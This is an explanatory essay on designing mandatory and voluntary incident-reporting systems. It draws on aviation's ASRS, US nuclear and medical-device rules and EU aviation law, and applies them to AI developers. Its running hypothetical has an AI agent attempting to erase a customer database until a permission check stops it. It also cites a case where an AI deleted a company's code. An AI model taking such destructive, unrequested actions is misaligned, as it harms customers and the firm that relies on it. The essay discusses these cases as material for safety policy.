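# Mandatory and Voluntary Incident Reporting, and Whether Voluntary Reports Survive Competition Between AI Developers

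## Incidents, near misses and the two tiers of reporting

In incident reporting, people who saw an accident, error or close call tell an organisation that can act on the information. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and the railways all rely on it. Usually the law requires reports of the most serious events, and a separate channel invites voluntary reports of less serious ones. Governments have begun to apply the same idea to artificial intelligence, where the firms that would report incidents also compete with one another. It is an open question whether they will keep reporting voluntarily under that competition.

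### Two close calls

Suppose an airline crew obeys an instruction to descend that was meant for another flight with a similar call sign. The controller catches the mistake and stops the descent before the plane gets closer to the aircraft below than the rules allow, and the passengers notice nothing.

Suppose an AI developer has given one of its agents (a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step direction) access to the company's servers. While clearing old files, the agent issues a command that would erase a database of customer records. A permission check blocks the command, and an engineer comes across the attempt in the logs the next morning.

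Both cases are hypothetical but plausible. The US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), a study of medical error that looked to aviation for models, noted that aviation's voluntary reporting system had warned about call signs throughout its 23 years, but no agency had found a permanent fix. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a real event in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, a worse outcome than in the hypothetical AI case.

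Both cases are near misses, meaning events that could have become incidents but did not. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety boundary. If the two aircraft had come closer than the rules allow, or if the agent had found a way around the permission check, the event would have been an incident even if nobody was hurt and no data was lost.

Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Wei and Heim treat near misses as one kind of incident. American aviation reserves "accident" for events that cause death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and uses "incident" for other events that affect or could affect safety. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the public AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly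 rich countries, covers only actual harm.

A reporting system also needs a trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. The airline's trigger might be any descent on another flight's clearance, and the developer's might be any attempt by an agent at an irreversible action that nobody requested. Reports go to a receiving body, which may or may not be the regulator. The captain and the engineer who found the log entry are individual reporters when they file on their own account. The airline and the developer are reporting firms when they file as organisations. The Institute of Medicine saw a use for both kinds of report, because an organisation's report signals some commitment to fixing the system and an individual's brings in what front-line staff know. Individuals and firms can have different interests, though. The engineer may be eager to warn people elsewhere about the agent's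 behaviour when the company's lawyers are not.

### Accountability and learning

Reports can help hold someone responsible for harm or help people prevent future harm. The Institute of Medicine thought the two purposes were compatible in principle but hard to satisfy together in practice. The difficulty is that they require different things of the reporter.

Accountability requires a named party, facts that an investigator can check, and some consequence if the facts are bad. Learning from an incident depends on candour, especially about details no investigator would have found unaided, such as that the crew was tired and half-listening, or that the engineer's team had seen the agent try something similar a month before and let it pass. A prosecutor or plaintiff would want those same details. If one office both collects the reports and imposes the penalties, a sensible reporter will write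 as little as the law permits, and the office will learn little that it could not have discovered anyway. If the office instead promises leniency to everyone, it gives up the power to impose full penalties even in cases where people died.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, at first ran the voluntary system itself, but had to move it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report to the body that polices them. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare for this reason. They add that a regulator may also prefer not to solicit reports that would make its own supervision look poor.

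The Institute of Medicine's 1999 report became the classic statement of the two-tier design. Its committee recommended a nationwide mandatory system in which hospitals, and later other providers, would report deaths and serious injuries from medical care to state governments in a standard format. The states would investigate, and the public would see the results. The committee also wanted separately run voluntary systems for errors that did little or no harm, with legal protection so that nobody could obtain the reports for use in a lawsuit.

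The mandatory tier generally covers events that a law or binding rule requires someone to report by a deadline, with a penalty for failing to do so. The voluntary tier covers events that people may report but are not punished for omitting. Voluntary reporting often comes with two protections. A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report, or the event it describes, will not count against the reporter within stated limits. Just culture is the broader rule that people are not punished for honest mistakes but are punished for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

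The committee had a practical reason for drawing the line there. It observed that serious adverse events are "easy to identify and hard to conceal". A death leaves records, so a hospital that doesn't report one runs a real risk of discovery. A near miss leaves almost no trace. In the AI example, the only record is a line in the developer's own logs, and no outsider would know that the developer had failed to report it. A penalty for not reporting has little force when nobody can detect the omission, which is a good part of the case for inviting near-miss reports instead of requiring them.

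The committee also wanted the mandatory tier to be narrow, because collecting reports costs money and reports are useless without analysis. But it thought mandatory reporting would leave careful hospitals at less of a competitive disadvantage, because every hospital would have to invest something in safety to comply.

The committee was more cautious about the voluntary tier than its recommendation's later reputation suggests. It declined to propose a single national voluntary system modelled on aviation's. It feared that there would be too many reports, doubted that one group of analysts could understand everything from medication to surgery, and thought it was too early to spend the money. It preferred to encourage existing specialised programmes.

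A legal duty to report does not guarantee that reports arrive. Colorado's mandatory hospital programme received 17 reports in its first two years, and more than 1,000 ten years later. The capture rate, the share of reportable events that people actually report, can be low in either tier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of poor compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. The Institute of Medicine noted that some experts consider all reporting ultimately voluntary, since people can evade even a mandate. That is close to the truth for events that only the reporter knows about, but it goes too far for deaths in hospitals.

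### Why collect near misses at all

The simplest argument for studying harmless incidents is that they are far more common than disasters, so an organisation that studies only its disasters has few cases to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. These are shares of reported incidents, so the true proportion of harmless ones is probably higher. Pooling reports also helps, because an error too rare for any one hospital to recognise as a pattern may be visible across a hundred of them.

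The second half of the case is that near misses share causes with accidents. If they didn't, their frequency would be of little use, but the evidence for shared causes is much more contested.

The idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich, whose manual *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) shaped workplace safety for decades. Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the tip. Heinrich also held that harmless accidents and major injuries have, on average, the same main causes. If that is right, a firm that removes the causes of harmless accidents will also have fewer major injuries.

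Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) disputes the ratio. Nobody has been able to produce the original data, and even the co-author of a later edition had only the earlier editions to work from. The claim also changed between editions without explanation. In the first edition, in 1931, the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". In the second they were instead "of the same kind", and the third added that they involved the same person. The fourth, published 28 years after the first, was the first to mention a study of more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that, at Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of those would have been accidents without injury, which firms rarely record. Nor can the ratio apply to every kind of accident, since a construction worker who fell from the tenth floor would then have a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

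Heinrich also counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, which meant roughly anything beyond first aid. The tip of his triangle therefore didn't represent catastrophes, and even his own work doesn't support quoting 300 to 1 as the ratio of near misses to disasters. Wei and Heim repeat an estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The match with Heinrich's number may be a coincidence, but the estimate deserves the same caution.

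On shared causes, Manuele argues that many serious injuries are unique events with complex causes, and that earlier records contain little that resembles them. He supports this with American insurance data for 1999 to 2003, when workplace injury claims were falling. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. This is decent evidence against the belief that cutting small accidents cuts large ones equally. It is weaker evidence that the two are unconnected, since the expensive claims did fall, and a claim's cost is only a rough measure of the injury's severity. Manuele also allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where there is a high-energy source, such as heavy vehicles or live electrical contacts.

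*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) was a later and much larger test, following more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years. Workplaces with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death over time, and the association was weaker for milder incidents, which gives the triangle its shape. But the shape depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity, so the results don't support a fixed ratio. The study also did not test Heinrich's claim that minor and serious accidents have common causes. A dangerous workplace could have many cut fingers and the occasional death for different reasons.

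So near misses are worth collecting, but selectively. A report is most informative when the event would have led to serious harm had one more thing gone wrong. The blocked deletion qualifies because only the permission check prevented an actual deletion. A thousand reports of a chatbot giving slightly wrong opening hours would probably be no help in understanding that risk. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries formally track near misses as part of detecting danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

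### Seven design choices

Whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary is one of seven design decisions that Wei and Heim identified by reviewing the literature. They used these decisions to classify the incident reporting systems of nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table shows the options for each decision alongside the Institute of Medicine's two tiers.

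| Design choice | Options in Wei and Heim | Mandatory tier (Institute of Medicine) | Voluntary tier (Institute of Medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Hospitals to state governments | Front-line staff or hospitals to an outside programme |
| Type of event | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
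| How far the risk materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Death or serious harm | Near misses and minor harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Largely open | Usually confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Investigation, follow-up and public results | Analysis and shared lessons |

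A hazard is a flaw in the AI system itself, such as an agent's tendency to delete too much. It becomes a situation once the AI system is somewhere the flaw can do damage, such as a live server. In a confidential reporting system, the receiving body knows who filed a report and keeps their identity secret, whereas in an anonymous one only the reporter knows. Confidential reporting systems usually depend on de-identification, which means removing anything that would reveal who filed a report or which firm it concerns.

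The choices constrain one another. A system meant for learning will struggle if it sends reports to a regulator that can issue fines, even if it promises confidentiality. Proposals for AI have often skipped these decisions. Of 30 academic and policy texts that Wei and Heim examined, only three addressed all seven, 21 did not mention the reporter's anonymity, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory. The framework is limited because Wei and Heim chose industries with robust reporting regimes, so their cases are better evidence of what working systems look like than of how often such systems fail.

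### What a pilot risks and what a company risks

A captain who reports that she descended on another aircraft's clearance puts her licence at risk. That risk is a serious deterrent, but the regulator controls it and can promise not to suspend her licence. If she believes the promise, she has little left to lose by reporting.

An AI developer that reports the blocked deletion faces a different kind of loss, because the report would reveal that its agents attempt destructive commands, and perhaps how its safeguards work. A rival could use the report to fix the same fault in its own product, then tell customers that it had never reported such an incident. The concern is greatest for frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's model will carry over to AI, partly because competition may discourage voluntary reports. Developers have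 already been reluctant to share details of their models and training data that investigators would need.

Bommasani and colleagues are less worried about disclosure in general. They argue that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that sensitive material can go to a government that keeps it secure. This may well protect trade secrets, but it does less for a developer whose customers learn that it had a close call. Competitors that had the same problem but filed nothing look safer, and no regulator can promise that those customers will stay.

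## Deciding what must be reported

A mandatory report hurts a company's competitive position less than a voluntary one, because its rivals must file the same report when the same thing happens to them. But it would be hard to make every report mandatory. A legal duty needs wording that an employee can apply under pressure and that a lawyer can't easily argue away later, and many of the events most worth knowing about are hard to define that clearly.

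Besides the trigger for a report, the tier's designer must decide who has to file it, how soon and with whom, and what happens to those who don't. The rules for US nuclear plants, European civil aviation and US medical devices differ considerably on these points.

### Harm, lists and judgement

The simplest trigger for reporting is harm that has already occurred. Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations requires US medical device makers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

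Even when nobody disputes that a patient died, a company can dispute the cause. A patient who dies with a pacemaker, for example, was usually ill to begin with. Part 803 leaves less room for this argument by requiring a report once information "reasonably suggests" that the device may have played a part, even if the manufacturer isn't convinced. However, the company need not report if a doctor or other qualified person reasonably concludes that the device was not involved.

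A rule that requires reports only when harm occurs also excludes every near miss. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes an AI incident as an event in which someone suffers harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The blocked deletion of the customer database would not count. Even after a successful deletion, a developer could dispute that the harm was "directly linked" to the agent's behaviour if an engineer had approved the agent's plan without reading it.

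A regulator can avoid the argument about harm by publishing a list of events that must be reported. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) contains such a list for aviation. As first published, it included any rejected take-off, any bird strike, a hard landing, and any crew use of the oxygen system. A pilot who rejects a take-off doesn't have to decide whether it was dangerous, and the controllers and everyone on board also know it happened. The list also covers confusion over call signs and departures from an air traffic clearance, so the airline's hypothetical near miss would belong in Europe's mandatory tier.

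Some items on such lists are numerical thresholds. An American nuclear plant must report an airborne release that exceeds 20 times the legal concentration limit, averaged over an hour. This threshold is easy to check, but a release at 19 times the limit does not meet it.

A list of reportable events can include only what the people writing it have thought of. Those who wrote aviation's list had decades of accidents to draw on. A list of AI incidents written in 2022 would probably have left out agents trying to delete databases, because few companies had given an agent that kind of access. Lists also have exceptions, and people can argue about what those exceptions cover. For example, US nuclear plants need not report that a safety system started up if this was part of a planned test, so whether they must report it can depend on what the plan included.

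The third kind of trigger relies on judgement. A US nuclear plant must report any event that leaves it, or its main safety barriers, "seriously degraded", and any condition outside its safety analysis that significantly degrades safety. Wording like this can cover events that nobody foresaw. It is also the easiest to dispute, because the company that would have to report decides whether the degradation was serious. Good engineers can honestly disagree about that, and a company with something to lose will tend to find one who thinks it wasn't serious. The regulator must then show that this opinion was unreasonable.

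Some triggers make the judgement easier to check. Nuclear plants must report a condition that could have prevented a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor or removing its heat, so mandatory reporting covers some near misses. But a plant need not report the failure of a single component under this requirement if other equipment in the same system was available to do the job. An inspector can use maintenance records to check whether a second pump was working, which is much easier than judging whether safety was "significantly" affected.

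Part 803 also covers near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury, although the manufacturer can still argue that such harm is unlikely.

In practice, all three bodies of rules mix these types. The European list includes items that apply only if the event "has or could have endangered" the aircraft or people, and a broad clause covering human performance that could have contributed to an accident. Under one American nuclear trigger, a plant must notify the regulator of any event related to health, safety or the environment if it plans a press release about the event or notifies another government agency. The plant then can't easily claim that the event was too trivial to report.

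A mandatory tier should probably rely on a list for most reports and add a judgement clause for events the list leaves out. The clause will catch fewer events than its wording suggests, but without it a company could keep quiet about something plainly dangerous because nobody had thought to list it.

### Who owes the report

At a US nuclear plant, the company that holds the operating licence must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) places the first duty on individuals. The captain must report, or the next in command if the captain can't. Air traffic controllers, maintenance staff, aircraft designers and people who fuel or load aircraft also have reporting duties. They normally report to their employer, which passes the details to the national authority or to the European Aviation Safety Agency.

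The device rules require reports from manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals. Manufacturers report to the FDA. Hospitals and similar facilities report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device.

This kind of overlap produces duplicate reports, but it also makes it riskier not to report. If a hospital reports a death and the manufacturer doesn't, the FDA can see that a report is missing. Different people also know about different incidents and details. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which employees of the US air traffic service contributed 7% of the reports in the government's database and added detail to another 7%. Only the developer could have reported the blocked deletion, but if it had succeeded, the customers whose records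 disappeared could have reported it too.

Penalties for failing to report also differ. In Europe, the regulation largely protects people who report from discipline for honest mistakes. A person who had a duty to report and intentionally failed to do so should lose that protection and face penalties. The EU also wants penalties for organisations that retaliate against reporters, fail to analyse the information they collect, or fail to act on the dangers they find.

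American medical device makers can be prosecuted for failing to report malfunctions. In 2003 a subsidiary of Guidant, a maker of heart devices, pleaded guilty to federal felonies that included failing to report thousands of malfunctions of a device for repairing aneurysms. The company paid $92.4 million. The case also shows that a manufacturer could withhold that many reports despite a clear legal duty to submit them.

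### How fast, and in how much detail

According to NRC training material, event reporting is meant both to help the emergency response and to feed operating experience back into the way plants run. A regulator that may have to help evacuate a town needs to hear within the hour. But a call that early does little to explain why a valve failed, because nobody at the plant knows yet.

The US nuclear rules therefore separate the fast report from the full one. Section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, governs the fast one. In its text of July 2026, the deadlines depend on the event:

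- If a plant declares an emergency, it must notify the NRC immediately after telling state or local authorities, and within one hour of the declaration. It also has one hour to report an authorised departure from the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence.
- It has four hours to report that it has begun a shutdown required by those specifications, that the reactor's protection system has shut down a running reactor outside a planned sequence, or that it is planning a press release about a safety matter.
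- It has eight hours to report a seriously degraded plant, a condition that could have disabled a safety function, or the transfer of a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital.

The first notice can be short, but the plant's operator must keep reporting while the event continues. It must immediately report any worsening, what its evaluations have found, and whether its protective measures are working. It must also report plant behaviour that it does not understand. This last requirement is unusual for a law, and useful because companies are inclined to wait until they have an explanation.

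*Licensee event report system*, Section 50.73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the plant to submit a full written report within 60 days of discovering the event. An expert unfamiliar with the plant must be able to follow the report. It must give the cause of each failure, if known, and discuss the circumstances of any human error that was a root cause. It must also describe corrective actions, similar earlier events at the plant, and other equipment that could have done the failed equipment's job. The report must include the manufacturer and model number of every failed component so that other plants can check whether they have the same part.

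Facilities that handle nuclear fuel follow a similar sequence. Under the NRC's *Appendix A to Part 70*, they must report an accidental nuclear chain reaction within an hour of discovering it, provide further information as it becomes available, and submit a written report within 60 days.

Reporting is slower in European aviation. An individual has 72 hours after becoming aware of an event to report it, and the employer then has up to 72 hours after learning of it to notify the authority, so a report can take six days to arrive without anyone missing a deadline. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send any preliminary analysis within 30 days of the individual's report, and final results, where required, within about three months. This pace suits a system whose declared purpose is prevention rather than blame. A separate EU regulation on investigations also covers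 accidents and serious incidents.

A device manufacturer usually has 30 calendar days to report an event. The deadline drops to five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Hospitals have ten working days. A manufacturer that learns something new after filing has 30 days to send a supplement.

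| | US nuclear plants | European civil aviation | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The licence holder | Named kinds of staff, then their employer | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities |
| Main triggers | Listed events, lost safety functions, serious degradation | A long published list, partly dependent on judgement | Death, serious injury, dangerous malfunction (hospitals: death and serious injury only) |
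| First report | 1, 4 or 8 hours | 72 hours to the employer, then 72 hours to the authority | 5 working days or 30 calendar days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals |
| Fuller account | 60 days from discovery | Preliminary analysis in 30 days, final results in about three months | Supplement within 30 days of new information |
| Main recipient | NRC | National authority or European agency | FDA, the manufacturer, or both |

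A short deadline works only if the first report can be incomplete. If a company had to explain the cause within eight hours, it would guess, and then have a reason to defend its guess. If the deadline is long and no first notice is required, the company's lawyers see the account before the regulator knows that anything happened. A brief first notice, such as one stating that the reactor shut down at 3:40, leaves lawyers little to reword.

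### An empty tier and a flooded one

If the trigger is too narrow, the mandatory tier collects almost nothing. In 2015 and 2016, for example, American electricity grid companies had to report a cyberattack only if it had compromised or disrupted a function needed for the grid's reliability, and they reported none in either year.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the grid's reliability, did not conclude from two years of zero reported incidents that nobody was attacking. In Order No. 848 (2018), it pointed out that a federal response team had dealt with 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector in 2016. That figure isn't directly comparable, because the energy sector is wider than the grid. But the regulator could learn very little about attackers from the zeros, so it ordered the industry to extend the reporting duty to attempts to break into the protected systems.

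The opposite failure is a trigger so broad that most reports don't matter. The best-documented dispute over this concerns the nuclear rules, which the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended to cut the burden of reporting events "of little or no safety significance". This is fairly strong evidence that the earlier triggers were too broad, because the regulator was judging reports it had itself required.

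The nuclear industry's trade body petitioned in 2018 to remove the immediate notices for everything short of an emergency, according to Sieracki's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff to work on a new rule, but to leave the job of gathering and verifying the information with the companies rather than shift it to NRC inspectors at the plants. In June 2024 Furstenau, in a paper of the same title, asked the commissioners to approve a proposal that would drop some of the reporting triggers. The one-, four- and eight-hour notices were still in the regulations in July 2026. They may change, because the NRC proposed a much wider rewrite of its reactor rules that month, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

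The industry's argument has some merit, because many events that require a telephone notice also require a written report. For those events, the dispute is about whether the regulator needs to know the same day. But NRC staff warned that dropping some of the notices could unacceptably reduce the agency's awareness of significant events as they happen, and make its work less open to the public. The dispute documents the cost of the notices, but does not establish that trivial ones ever caused the NRC to overlook an important one.

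Broad triggers also encourage defensive filing, where a company reports an event to avoid blame and not because the report is informative. If a company faces a penalty for omitting a report but none for sending a useless one, it will report anything a regulator might later complain about. The useless reports make serious ones harder for the regulator to notice, which could benefit a company that has an alarming event to report.

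The receiving body can manage some of the volume. The FDA gets more than two million device reports a year, and since 2018 it has let manufacturers combine many malfunctions into quarterly summaries. In Europe, each stored report carries a safety risk classification, which the authority or the agency reviews and can change. Such sorting helps only if there are enough analysts to do it. For AI, it would be safer to start with a list that is somewhat too short and add to it than to require a report of every odd output and hope to find the dangerous ones later. It would also be risky to limit the first list to events that caused harm, since the grid's reporting rule did that and drew no reports for two years.

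### Just below the line

Reporting is voluntary for events that fall just below the threshold the designer sets. Under the old grid standard, a break-in that the company stopped in time fell below the threshold, although other companies might have learned more from it than from a successful attack. A voluntary channel may catch some of these events, but Dixon and Frase found that reliance on voluntary reports in American healthcare had left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. Moving an event below the threshold therefore loses some reports, and those that do arrive may not be comparable.

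European aviation law covers mandatory and voluntary reporting in one regulation. Every aviation organisation must run a voluntary reporting system for events outside the mandatory list and for reports from people who have no duty to file. Using the system is optional, but the organisation must pass any report that may involve an actual or potential safety risk to the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency. Countries may also require organisations to pass on every voluntary report.

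So "voluntary" describes the individual's choice, not the company's. If AI developers worked under the same rule, the engineer who found the blocked deletion could decide whether to report it. If she did, her employer would have to send the report to the regulator, even if its lawyers preferred to keep quiet. The company would still judge whether the event posed a risk, so it would keep some influence over what the regulator received.

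If a company's duty to report begins only when it knows about an incident, it has a reason not to investigate. Suppose the engineer sees a permission error in the logs and isn't sure what caused it. If she investigates, she may find that an agent tried to delete the database, which the company might then have to report. She could instead close the ticket as a routine error, and the company would have nothing to report and nobody would have lied. The temptation is strongest under a judgement trigger, because deciding whether safety was significantly degraded takes work that the company can choose not to do.

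The device rules do the most to prevent this. A manufacturer generally becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees does, so it can't delay the deadline by leaving complaints with the sales staff. For five-day reports, however, the deadline depends on what managers or specialist staff know. The manufacturer is also responsible for information it could get by contacting the hospital or testing the device, and it must investigate each event, so failing to investigate is itself a violation.

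Under the nuclear rules, a plant that discovers an old problem must generally report it if it occurred within the previous three years. If the problem was a condition that could have disabled a safety function, and it was already over when the plant discovered it, that trigger alone doesn't require a telephone call, but the plant must still submit the written report.

Another provision makes it easier to admit a missed check. If a plant's operator discovers that a required equipment test is overdue, runs it, and finds that the equipment works, the operator does not have to report the delay as a breach of the plant's operating limits. The exemption does not apply if the equipment fails the test, so the operator may still worry about what the test will find.

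A developer that doesn't log its agents' blocked commands will never discover the attempted deletion, however strictly the law defines discovery. Nuclear power and aviation rules both treat the loss of information as reportable in its own right. A nuclear plant has eight hours to report a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency, such as the failure of much of its control room instrumentation. The European aviation list includes significant malfunctions of flight recorders. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a duty to report when it can no longer see what its agents are doing.

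## Setting up a voluntary channel: aviation's two programmes

People use a voluntary channel only if they expect filing a report to do some good and not to hurt them. American aviation has two such channels. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), anyone who sees a safety problem can report it to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. ASRS relies heavily on this anonymity. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own airline under an agreement about how the airline and the regulator will treat them, and a committee of company, union and regulator representatives decides what to do.

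### A warning that stopped at one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in a storm. The crew misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to the magazine Aviation Safety, they promptly reported this to United's new internal safety programme, and United sent a notice to all its pilots, but nobody told TWA's pilots.

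United doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) interview, former ASRS director Linda Connell recalled that United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the confusing clearances. She said the FAA replied that it didn't know what to do with the information.

In spring 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme, which failed. Its form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. Connell says that no reports arrived in six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a legal history, cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. That would mean the FAA had received at least a few, unless the comparison was with an older scheme.

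Pilots had another reason to be wary of the FAA besides its power to punish them. According to Eisenbraun, people who had helped with an earlier FAA study of near mid-air collisions believed the agency had manipulated their data or left it out. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that the reports could not go to the agency.

So the FAA turned to NASA, whose Ames Research Center in California was already studying human error in aviation and had no power over anyone's licence. The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after a few changes, including keeping the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. ASRS began work on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early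 account of the programme. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins.

### From the cockpit to the database

If the captain who descended on another flight's clearance decides to report it to NASA, she fills in a form, almost certainly online. Her name and contact details go on an identification strip, separate from her account of what happened.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how reports are handled. NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days. Most of the analysts have had long careers as pilots, controllers or mechanics. They check for accidents and crimes, which NASA does not keep confidential. Accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes go to the Justice Department. The FAA gets both, with the reporter's name still attached. NASA therefore warns people not to send such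 reports to ASRS. The captain's report describes neither an accident nor a crime, so it stays with the analysts.

They also decide how urgent the report is. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA can send an alert before the full analysis is finished. NASA gives every report a broad category and groups reports of the same event, so if the first officer and the controller also filed, their accounts would join the captain's in a single record. Only some reports go on to detailed analysis. Connell put the share that reaches the public database at about 7%.

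If something in the report is unclear, an analyst may telephone the captain to ask, for example, how long she had been on duty or whether she had noticed the other flight's call sign earlier. He has to call before NASA returns her identification strip, because NASA keeps no copy and could not find her afterwards. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.

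NASA then sends the strip back to the captain as her receipt. Analysts remove anything else that might identify her, including the location, and replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". After a final check, the coded record enters the database and NASA destroys the original. Nobody can then trace the report to her, which also means nobody can check her story or ask her more questions.

NASA sends an alert to whoever could fix the problem. In 2023 it passed on a report about taxiway markings at Los Angeles, and the airport answered that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. The same year, an FAA office found that one of its charts showed a different holding pattern from the controllers' chart, and promised a correction.

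NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) but can't order anyone to fix the hazards reported to it. One of ASRS's rapid analyses covered similar call signs, a hazard it had long warned about without getting a permanent fix.

### What the FAA promises in return

The captain has two protections. The first is a regulation, section 91.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime.

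That rule does nothing about evidence from elsewhere. The controller who stopped the captain's descent knows what happened, and the FAA may hear of it from him. The second protection covers this case. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular with the number 00-46F, the agency may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

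- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found, in any enforcement action, that she committed a violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

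The returned strip is her proof. According to AOPA, the allowance for late discovery dates from 2011. Before then, a pilot who first learned of a problem when an inspector called weeks later could miss the deadline, but many FAA officials gave such pilots the benefit anyway.

This waiver is narrower than "immunity", the name pilots give it. After a finding of violation, the captain cannot use it again for five years. The circular does not rule out revoking a licence. It is also not legally binding, so the FAA could presumably withdraw the waiver more easily than it could change the regulation.

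In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. The waiver was much broader then. One timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, whoever had filed it, and the FAA closed its investigation once it learned that a report existed. Bond said the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

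The aviation organisations objected, and so did John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA. Burton found that in more than a quarter of the halted cases, the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures.

The compromise reached later that year was close to today's terms. It limited the waiver to people who filed a report and could prove it, and let the FAA finish its investigations. Eisenbraun expected this to discourage reports from people with an earlier violation, because they no longer qualified for the waiver. He also expected more reports per incident, since one person's report no longer protected their colleagues.

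### Ten thousand reports a month

The narrower waiver did not stop people from filing. ASRS averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it generally received more than 10,000 a month and had received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

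These totals don't measure how often the events happen, and not all of the growth comes from people deciding to write to NASA. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to renew its reporting forms, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100, or 85%, from their internal systems. Most reports that reach NASA were therefore first written on an airline's form. Forwarding also helps keep the system cheap. NASA put the contract cost of processing ASRS reports at roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 per report.

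People don't file only to protect themselves. Connell said that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with an infraction. Some of those people may have filed just in case, but many had little to gain from a waiver. The waiver may still matter, though, because the other 58% presumably involved at least a possible infraction.

### Reporting inside the airline

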